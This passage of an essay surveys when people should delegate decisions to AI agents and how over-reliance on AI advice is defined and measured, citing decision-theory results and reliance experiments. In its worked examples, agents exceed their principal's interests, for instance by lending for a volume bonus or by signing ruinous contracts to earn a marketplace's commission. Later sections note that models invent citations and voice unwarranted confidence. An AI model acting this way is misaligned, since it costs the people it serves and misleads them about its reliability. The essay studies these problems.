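The traveller could assume that the agent wanted her to arrive. Herrmann and colleagues drop that assumption and ask again when she should be willing to delegate every problem. According to their Theorem 3.4, two conditions must hold once she learns exactly what the agent believes and wants. Whenever she then prefers one act to another, the agent must prefer it too, and whenever the agent thinks *X* is likelier than *Y*, she must think *X* is at least as likely as *Y*. So she can disagree with the agent beforehand, but she must agree with it almost completely after learning its beliefs and desires.

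The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. It also assumes that any two acts can combine into a third. For example, a person who can take the train or the coach can also take the train if it rains and the coach otherwise. (Two further conditions deal with ties and with the existence of guaranteed outcomes.) The assumption about combining acts makes the theorem strict. Suppose that, knowing the agent's beliefs and values, she would still prefer the coach while it would prefer the train. Then there is a decision problem with two options that differ only when the agent has those beliefs and values, in which case one option is the coach and the other is the train. She can only lose by delegating this problem. The theorem is about delegating every problem, including this one, so even a single disagreement means she cannot rationally delegate them all.

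This is also a reason not to read too much into the theorem. The test is whether delegating is ever worse, regardless of how much or how often, so an agent that would cost her 5 euros on one unlikely booking fails just as one that would empty her bank account does.

The requirement is much weaker for a single kind of problem. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet that pays 1 euro if it rains. The delegator doesn't yet know the price of the bet. She thinks rain is 50% likely, and she knows that the agent will estimate either 60% or 40%. She also thinks the agent is badly underconfident, because she is certain that it will rain if the estimate is 60% and that it won't if the estimate is 40%.

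She should let the agent decide, whatever the price turns out to be. At 50 cents, she would break even on average by buying the ticket herself, but the agent will buy only if it is going to rain, which gains her 25 cents on average. Below 40 cents the agent always buys and above 60 cents it never does, as she would on her own. The two would still disagree about some bets, because if she learned that the agent's estimate was 60%, she would pay 90 cents for the ticket and the agent would refuse.

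In this example the agent and the delegator want the same thing and differ only in their beliefs, but she can also tolerate some difference in values. Suppose the agent also earns a commission of 5 cents on each ticket, so it buys at any price up to 5 cents above its own estimate. It now always buys below 45 cents, never buys above 65 cents, and in between buys only if it will rain. She still does at least as well as she would alone at every price, and this holds for any commission up to 10 cents. With a commission of 15 cents, the agent would buy at 52 cents whether or not rain was coming, and she would lose 2 cents on average by delegating.

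Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, proves that for decisions with two states and two actions, a more capable agent can't necessarily tolerate a larger conflict of interest with the delegator without doing harm. Delegation strictly benefits the delegator only if the agent's information can lead it to either action and she would have made the same choice had she seen that information. Xu's agent is a human expert who also sees an algorithm's prediction, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

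Suppose a bank earns 1,000 euros on a loan if the borrower repays and loses 4,000 euros if he defaults. The bank should lend only if repayment is more than 80% likely. Its agent earns a bonus for lending volume and lends whenever repayment is more than 60% likely. Based on the application file, repayment is 55% likely, but the agent may have information that isn't in the file. Where the table lists two estimates, they are equally likely.

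| What the agent knows beyond the file | Its estimate of repayment | When it lends | Average result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | Never | 0 |
| A little | 45% or 65% | At 65% | −375 euros |
| A lot | 20% or 90% | At 90% | +250 euros |

The slightly better-informed agent does more damage than the ignorant one, because it learns just enough to act on its bias. The bank gains only when the agent's information moves its estimate across the whole range where it and the bank disagree, from below 60% to above 80%.

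### When the agent meets different problems

So far we have assumed that the agent faces the same problems the delegator would have faced. In practice, an AI agent may contact hundreds of suppliers or enter negotiations that she would never have started. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of acts open to an agent its reach. When the agent's reach differs from hers, the delegator has to compare the distribution of problems she would face, and how well she would handle them, with the distribution the agent would face, and how well it would handle them.

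Having access to more options can be reason enough to delegate to another agent. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box whenever its expected value is not negative. Alice can reach three boxes and gains 0.67 on average. Bob can reach those three and two more that contain only gains, and he averages 1.90. Alice would do better by delegating even to an agent that was trying to harm her if its worst option was better for her than her own best one.

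These figures are average payoffs. Herrmann and colleagues instead use a score of losses minus gains, and they count missing a good gamble as a loss. Taking a good gamble therefore improves the score twice, by adding a gain and by avoiding a loss, so the choice with the better score can have the lower average payoff.

Consider a shopkeeper who gets one offer of stock a week. Six in ten offers would earn her 100 euros and the others would lose her 100, and she can't tell them apart. If she accepts them all, she makes 20 euros a week on average. An AI agent would judge 90% of the offers correctly, but it sends every purchase through a marketplace that takes 10 euros from her. It accepts nine-tenths of the good offers and a tenth of the bad ones, so she would make

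0.6 × 0.9 × 90 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 110 = 44.20 euros a week.

The agent doesn't quite serve her interests, and she should use it anyway.

Now suppose the agent can also sign contracts with sellers anywhere in the world. One in a hundred of the offers it meets is now an exclusive contract that would cost her 10,000 euros. The marketplace earns more from large contracts, and the agent signs half of these. Her weekly average becomes

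0.99 × 44.20 − 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = −6.24 euros.

The agent handles ordinary offers as well as before, but the set of problems it meets has changed, and she would now do better on her own. She would do better still by keeping the agent but not letting it sign contracts.

She could try to find this out by using the agent for a while. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a delegator who learns by trial and error whether to delegate, and found that she settled on the right policy as long as payoffs didn't vary much. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. In the shopkeeper's case, for example, there is a 61% chance that the agent gets through the first hundred offers, almost two years of trading, without signing a ruinous contract, and its record would then look excellent.

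### When the delegator knows the agent's bias

Economists who study organisations often assume that the delegator knows what the agent wants. For example, a head of marketing wants a bigger budget than is good for the firm, and everyone knows roughly how much bigger. The firm can let him set the budget, or it can ask for his advice and decide itself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the delegator's uncertainty.

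Delegating can be better than asking for advice because the agent's bias limits what he can credibly tell her. Suppose the right budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000 euros, and the agent always wants 10,000 more than that. If she delegates, the budget will be 10,000 too high every time. If she asks him for an exact figure, he will inflate it, she will discount it, and he will inflate it further, so she learns nothing from exact figures. In the standard model of such advice, he can credibly tell her only whether the right budget is below or above 30,000. She then sets it at 15,000 or 65,000, and her typical error (the root mean square) is about 17,500.

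The argument for delegating depends on an adviser who shades his advice strategically. If an AI model honestly reports what it knows, even though it would choose differently, the delegator should take the report and decide for herself. People are also more honest than the theory predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers knew the facts and managers didn't. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the managers' and mainly distorted it when they didn't, and managers often chose to keep the decision. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also point out that Dessein's result can fail if the conflict itself depends on something only the agent knows. Someone using an AI model is closer to that situation, because she seldom knows which of the model's choices its training has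 skewed.

Managers in the experiment could also delegate partially, by removing some of the three projects before the worker chose. If there is a 60% chance that their interests match, a manager can expect 60 points from giving the worker a free choice, 70 from removing the project that a worker with opposed interests would pick, and 64 from leaving only one project. When interests match, removing that project loses points in one of three situations, the one where it was the best project for both of them. A free choice is better when interests match more than 70% of the time. The managers did tighten their restrictions as interests diverged.

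Many companies instead let an AI agent propose an action and have a person approve it. According to Dessein, keeping such a veto is usually worse for the delegator than full delegation, unless the delegator's and agent's interests conflict extremely. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this with a model in which the veto is better, provided that it deters the agent from proposing bad projects and that such projects are common enough. Dessein's model also assumes that agents know the facts and never make mistakes. A person who reviews an AI agent's proposals may catch mistakes as well as conflicts of interest, so Dessein's model probably understates the value of a veto over AI.

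### When the agent has no consistent preferences

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, meaning that each has stable values and picks whatever serves those values best on average. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists the four axioms behind expected utility. An agent must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness), its preferences must not run in a circle (transitivity), parts that two gambles share must not affect the choice between them (independence), and its preferences must not jump when probabilities change slightly (continuity).

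Language models often break these rules. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of 50 items, in both orders and with several wordings. In one task, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found more such inconsistency than any single ranking with random noise could produce. A mixture of several rankings often predicted a model's choices better, as if the model switched between rankings from one answer to the next.

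The problem also affects errands like booking a trip. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested six models on numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay for a particular flight or hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. Larger models don't reliably do better. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%.

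Models look much more orderly in other tests. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that one ranking for each model and topic correctly predicted about 94% of the choices that weren't used to build it, but it also reported a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but that adding an option often changed how a model chose between the others. These findings are compatible because a ranking can predict most choices and still fail on the rest, and how often it fails depends on the questions. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each made 12 sets of choices. A single order of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets, and no model passed on all 12 of its sets.

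Herrmann and colleagues accept that neural networks may not fit their assumption, but they reply that an ideal standard can guide people even when nobody fully meets it. They also argue that their result sets a lower bound on the difficulty, because if delegating everything to a transparent and consistent agent requires near-complete agreement with it, delegating everything to an opaque and inconsistent one won't be easier.

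The second reply holds up well. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the delegator ranks all three consistently without ties, they must disagree about at least one pair. One disagreement is enough to rule out delegating everything. Narrower delegation depends less on the assumption, because the shopkeeper only needs to know how often the agent accepts each kind of offer, not why. But she has to observe this on offers like her own, because an inconsistent model's preferences on one set of questions don't reliably predict what it will buy.

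## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

The shopkeeper could work out whether to use her agent because she knew how often it would judge an offer correctly. People who take advice from an AI model seldom know how often it is right, so they decide based on how much they trust it. Engineers studied the same problem in autopilots and factory controls long before chatbots existed, and researchers who study AI advice use much of the same vocabulary. These researchers have developed several measures of whether people follow advice when they should, but the measures can give very different results for the same person.

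### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help someone reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is her behavior, which trust alone does not determine. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a tourist who distrusts a map app may follow it anyway because she has no other map.

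People can rely on automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Engineers call it "misuse" when people rely on automation inappropriately and "disuse" when they reject its capabilities. Researchers who study AI advice usually call following wrong advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance".

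Lee and See wanted trust to match what a system can do, and they described several ways it can fail to. Calibration is how closely someone's trust in a system matches its capability. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, so it is poor if someone trusts a model that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions. For example, a manager might trust OpenAI's agents to check training runs but not to do complex coding.

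Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires, but the answers predict behaviour poorly, so reliance has to be measured by observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

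The simplest behavioural measure is how often a person's decisions match the AI's:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the AI's ÷ all decisions.

Its weakness is that someone who thinks like the AI will score highly even if she never looks at its advice. Most experimenters therefore ask people to decide on their own first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They can then leave out the cases in which the person already agreed with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the resulting formula:

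switch fraction = decisions switched to match the AI's ÷ decisions with initial disagreement.

If the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a buyer thinks a used car is worth 4,000 euros, an AI model estimates 5,000, and she settles on 4,750. Her weight of advice is the amount she moved divided by the gap between the two initial estimates, which is 750 ÷ 1,000, or 0.75. It would be 0 if she ignored the model and 1 if she adopted its figure. If the model had also estimated 4,000, the weight would be undefined because the gap would be zero.

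All three measures show how much people rely on advice, but not whether they should. For example, someone who always switches to an incompetent adviser's answer has a switch fraction of 100%.

### Four outcomes and two ratios

Appropriate reliance usually means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a measure that about half of recent studies use. A person's first decision, the AI's advice and her final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The measure leaves out the four in which the AI confirms her first decision, because nobody can tell whether she then relied on the AI or on herself.

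Suppose a clerk judges whether each of 100 insurance claims is genuine, sees an AI model's answer and decides again. In 40 cases she is wrong at first and the AI is right. In 20 she is right at first and the AI is wrong. Both are right in 30 cases and both are wrong in 10, and she keeps her first answer whenever the two agree.

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
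| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 12 |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the AI's useful corrections that she accepts, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of its misleading advice that she resists:

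RAIR = correct AI reliance ÷ cases where only the AI was right = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ cases where only the person was right = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%.

The clerk alone would have been right in 20 + 30 = 50 cases. With advice she is right in 30 + 8 + 30 = 68. The AI alone would have been right in 40 + 30 = 70, and a clerk who could always tell good advice from bad would have been right in 40 + 20 + 30 = 90.

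Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when people do better with advice than either they or the AI would do alone. The clerk does not meet that standard, even though the advice raised her accuracy by 18 points. Her accuracy is 30 + 40 × RAIR + 20 × RSR, and she resisted 8 of the 20 pieces of bad advice. With the same RAIR, she would have had to resist at least 11 to beat the AI.

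Someone who follows the AI in a random 70% of disagreements will have, on average, an RAIR of 70% and an RSR of 30%. Whatever the percentage, a random follower's two ratios add up to 100% on average. The clerk's add up to 115%, so she is only slightly better than random at telling good advice from bad. She was right in 68 cases, while a random follower who followed the AI as often as she did would be right in 64 on average.

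This comparison changes the interpretation of one of Schemmer and colleagues' own results. They asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Among people who saw the advice without an explanation, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two ratios add up to only 101.5%, and people would get about the same result by keeping their first answer roughly 70% of the time, whatever the AI said. The high RSR therefore reflects participants' reluctance to change their answers, and is little evidence that they could tell right advice from wrong.

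Reporting both ratios still has a clear advantage over a single score, which can hide differences between them. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw other explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a single score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, people can raise such a score just by following its advice more often.

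### Relying too often, or in the wrong cases

The clerk's results give conflicting evidence about whether she relied on the AI too much or too little. She did worse than the AI alone, so she would have gained by always following it, which suggests she relied on it too little. But she made 12 errors by following bad advice and only 10 by rejecting good advice, which suggests she relied on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out the same contradiction in published studies in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They resolve it by separating how often someone follows the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases.

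Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when the two disagree. The clerk followed it in 30 + 12 = 42 of 60 disagreements, or 70%. They compare her with a rational decision-maker who sees the same claim, the clerk's first answer and the AI's answer, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. If the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement, this ideal clerk follows the AI in the 40 cases where it is right and scores 90. The real clerk follows it in two more cases than the ideal clerk, so she over-relies slightly.

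To find out what those two extra cases cost, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real clerk does. She would follow it in the 40 cases where it is right and 2 where it is wrong, and score 88. The clerk's shortfall of 22 points then splits in two:

- relying at the wrong rate costs 90 − 88 = 2 points;
- failing to tell good advice from bad costs 88 − 68 = 20 points.

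Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by the largest improvement that combining the two sources could give over the better source alone. Here that is 90 − 70 = 20 points, so the reliance loss is 0.1 and the discrimination loss is 1.0. Training this clerk to trust the AI a little less would achieve almost nothing, because she needs help seeing which claims the AI gets wrong.

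This assumes that the files contain enough information to settle each disagreement. If they don't, and nothing distinguishes the AI's good advice from its bad advice, the best policy is to follow the AI every time, because it is right in 40 of the 60 disagreements. That policy would score 70, and a clerk who follows the AI 70% of the time would be under-relying considerably. The same record can therefore count as slight over-reliance or serious under-reliance, depending on what the clerk could have known. Researchers seldom know this exactly, so Guo and colleagues calculate a range. For the upper end, they treat every case as distinguishable. For the lower end, they group similar cases and calculate how well someone could do by choosing one policy per group.

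Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments in this way. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from the US law school admission test. They suspected that explanations of the advice had failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

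The second experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), used fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by considering their opinions as well as the AI's, so participants had almost no chance of beating the AI, however well they relied on it. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who recorded their own prediction before seeing the AI's relied on it at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at telling when to rely on it.

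The framework also lets researchers account for stakes because it measures losses in payoffs, whereas RAIR and RSR count every case equally. If paying a fraudulent claim costs an insurer 20,000 euros and wrongly querying a genuine one costs 50, a clerk could improve both ratios while losing the company more money. However, the framework covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't fit the car buyer who settles on a price in between. Discrimination loss can also come from people misjudging either the AI's reliability on a case or their own, and these two errors call for different remedies.

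### Where the measures disagree and what they miss

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Ten used an older definition that counts every case in which the AI was wrong, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' definition, and two used another that focuses on whether the technology dominates the user. The review also lists formulas that divide by all initial disagreements. The different denominators give very different results for the clerk.

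| Cases counted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases where the AI was wrong (or right) | 22 of 30 = 73% | 10 of 70 = 14% |
| Cases where only the AI was wrong (or right) | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 40 = 25% |
| All initial disagreements | 12 of 60 = 20% | 10 of 60 = 17% |

Over-reliance looks five times as common as under-reliance by the first count but about equally common by the last, so a reader who compares rates of over-reliance across studies has to check the denominator first. The labels also conflict. When someone replaces their own wrong answer with the AI's right one, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, while under the dominance definition it is "beneficial over-reliance".

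Much of the disagreement is about the ten cases where the clerk and the AI were both wrong. The older definition counts them as over-reliance, although she would have made the same mistakes alone. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out, which is safer but can hide a real effect, because she might have rechecked a doubtful claim if the AI had not agreed with her.

The AI can also influence what people think before they see its advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people use an AI tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. They noticed during the study that repeated use could change the first answers people gave before each piece of advice. If a user's first answers drift towards the AI's, she will disagree with it less often, and her switch fraction may fall even as the AI's influence on her grows.

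These measures work even less well for long tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who work with a language model over many turns don't make one clear decision to accept or reject its advice. Someone may adopt a model's framing of a problem, reject its conclusion and keep two of its paragraphs. Reliance on an AI agent is harder still to measure, because the agent can take many actions per prompt and the user has no first answer of her own to compare with most of them.

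Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a model's text survives in the final version, how the model's influence builds up from turn to turn, whether people check sources, and whether they catch errors planted by researchers. The last two seem most useful for delegation. A user may keep every line an agent wrote because she tested it all or because she read none of it, and the same amount of text survives either way.

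RAIR and RSR are undefined for judgment calls because both require a right answer. Researchers can still use switch fraction and weight of advice to measure how much persuasive advice changes an expert's answer when she is choosing between defensible options, but they can't tell from these measures whether she should have changed it.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise, mostly crowdworkers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most looked at one-off decisions, but people may rely on a system differently after using it for a month.

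### Judging by outcomes or by what the person could have known

A deeper problem with the usual definition is that it makes appropriate reliance depend on how things turn out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, and a banker follows both predictions. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the banker relied appropriately on the first prediction and over-relied on the second, although she had no way to tell them apart.

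Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded. They prefer a strategy-graded one, under which relying on an AI is appropriate when the person should expect it to do better than she would. This is close to the rule from decision theory for when to let an agent choose. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, she should normally follow it when she is unsure. Following it is still reasonable in the one case in 100,000 that it gets wrong.

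They also show that people can rely on an AI perfectly, as graded by outcomes, and still make poor decisions. In their example, an AI that classifies images into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, but two users can tell from its explanations exactly when it is right. Both follow it in those cases and otherwise decide for themselves, so both rely on it perfectly. But one user is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%.

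What someone should expect of an AI depends on what she knows about it. If she knows only its average record, her best option is either to always follow it or to never follow it. If she also knows which cases are difficult for it, she can choose when to override it, as photographers override automatic exposure in snow. She can also use knowledge of which way it tends to err. For example, if a screening tool almost never raises a false alarm but often misses problems, she can accept its alarms and check the cases it clears.

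Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes, because people often use language models for tasks where no output is simply correct. Under their proposal, a person who uses a model relies on it appropriately if she achieves what she wanted and over-relies if she doesn't. They would measure the outcome immediately for a factual question, but days or weeks later for advice or a plan.

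Judging reliance by outcomes makes it possible to study questions such as whether to change jobs, but it also lets luck affect the result. A man who puts his savings into one risky share on a chatbot's advice would count as having relied appropriately if the share doubled. Under-reliance is even harder to establish, because a researcher would have to show that a person failed without the model and would have succeeded with it. Outcomes are much better evidence about a way of working than about a single decision. Over 10,000 loans, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so a bank that loses more with an AI than without it has a reason to change something, even if each decision looked sensible.

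It is fairer to judge a single decision by what the person could have known, including what a reasonable check would have revealed. Counting only what she actually knew would reward her for not looking. Suppose the insurer's AI judges 99% of claims correctly but approves one with a bill from a hospital that closed two years ago. A clerk who signs it without opening the file has good reason, given the AI's record, to expect the approval to be right. She still over-relied, because a minute's reading would have exposed the fraud. If no one in her position could have detected the forgery, she relied appropriately even though the claim was fraudulent. How much checking to expect of her depends on how long a check takes, how likely it is to find an error and how much the error would cost.

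## How fluent and confident answers raise reliance

A clerk who signs a claim without opening the file has usually decided that the AI's answer looks good enough, often because it is well written. A clear, detailed and well-organised answer from a person is some evidence that she knows the subject, because most people find it hard to write that way about things they don't understand. A language model can write just as well when its facts are wrong, so readers who judge it by the same standard will trust its wrong answers too much. Ibrahim and colleagues write that models also imitate outward signs of expertise such as citations and structured responses, and they mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a model had invented.

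### What makes an answer look right

How easy a statement is to read, which psychologists call its "fluency", affects whether people believe it, even when no AI is involved. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. The experiments on AI described below don't isolate the effect of fluency, because all the answers they use are easy to read.

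Confident wording has a larger and better-tested effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had three models answer exam or trivia questions and state that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of how likely the answer was to be right. Participants' estimates of the chance that an answer was correct fell with each step down in stated confidence. But models rarely express doubt unless asked, and their usual explanations gave people little idea of which answers to believe.

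Steyvers and colleagues tested how well a model's internal probability for its answers and people's confidence in those answers separated right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the internal probability, which users don't normally see, was higher for the right answer in 75 to 78% of pairs. People who read the model's usual explanation were more confident in the right answer in only 59 or 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

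Steyvers and colleagues found that people also believed an answer more when the text was longer. They compared bare statements of about nine words, short explanations of 24 to 34 words, and long explanations with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The longer text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on the same measure with long explanations and 57% with bare statements. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all now old, but the finding may well still hold because it is about readers.

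Explanations also make people less inclined to ask questions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with an AI model's answer. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. When a wrong answer had no explanation, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it had one. Participants rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right answers (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7).

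Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so many participants would have given the same wrong answer unaided. The high agreement with wrong answers therefore doesn't mean that the AI misled four people in five. The change in agreement when an explanation appears is better evidence of the AI's influence.

Many models now also show reasoning steps before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that these steps can make a model seem to have human mental abilities, which makes deferring to it seem plausible. This reasonably extends the findings on explanations, but it is an argument rather than an experimental result.

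### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

Just having an answer available may also affect people. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer, and some had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that online texts seldom mention, and the model got nearly all of them wrong. They queried the model live in the first experiment and showed its saved wrong answers in the others.

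In the first two experiments, there was no reward for right answers or penalty for wrong ones. In the other three, half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. People chose whether to see the advice except in Study 4, where it appeared beside every question.

| Study | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Right answers, without AI → with AI |
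|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% → 6% | Not measured |
| 1b | No | 44% → 3% | Not measured |
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

"I don't know" answers nearly disappeared in every study, even when people hadn't asked for advice. Among unpaid participants in the last three studies, AI access cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average among unpaid participants rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

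If people had used the AI only on questions they would otherwise have declined to answer, they would have had at least as many right answers as before. Some must therefore have given up answers that would have been right, though the scoring may exaggerate this slightly. "A car" was an acceptable answer to the question about Monica, so a vague guess could earn a point, while someone who copied the model's "Fiat 500" presumably got none.

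Paying for accuracy helped only partly, raising the share of right answers among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. When advice was optional, paid participants asked for it on 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 for unpaid participants. With AI available, payment did not clearly change the share of "I don't know" answers in Study 2 and raised it by about 6 percentage points in Studies 3 and 4. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining to answer, but found no sign of this. Under the payment rule in Study 2, participants would have lost an average of about 38 cents over six questions with AI and 8 cents without it, while anyone who declined all six would have lost nothing.

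Choosing questions that the AI gets wrong makes it easier to tell whether people are using its advice sensibly or accepting whatever appears. If the advice had been good, a fall in "I don't know" answers would have been an improvement, and either behavior could have explained it. Here the advice added almost no knowledge, so the fall shows that people will answer, and feel sure, without knowing any more than before.

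Because of the same choice, the accuracy figures don't measure the usual effect of AI. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered these questions correctly, although all three got the one about Monica's vehicle wrong. With one of those models, people might well have done better than they did alone. The title of Constantin's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026), a news report on the study, is therefore easy to misread as a general finding about AI advice.

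The results also don't show that participants behaved unreasonably, because they didn't know the AI was wrong. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film questions right has some reason to expect it to be right again. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, because the tool was wrong. The participants did over-rely on it if judged by outcomes, but the case against them is weaker given what they could have known. It is also unknown whether "I don't know" answers become as rare when the AI is usually right.

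### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as opposed to using it as a tool while still thinking the problem through. Its three main experiments used seven puzzles that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the same people the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short rationale.

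In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on a little over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who got more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

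Some people who "followed" wrong advice would have made the same mistake anyway, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of first. So the fall from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better. People consulted the chatbot on only about half the puzzles, so the harm on those puzzles was probably larger, around 27 points if wrong advice had no effect on the others.

Across all the experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that was wrong gave its answer 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave classified as surrender. This measure can't distinguish someone who accepted the answer without thinking from someone who thought hard and made the same mistake. However, people who trusted AI more surrendered more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking surrendered less often, as one would expect if many of those who surrendered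 weren't really checking. In Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary of the theory, AI is a third mode of thought, as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation, but seven trick puzzles can't establish a claim that broad.

### When skipping the check makes sense

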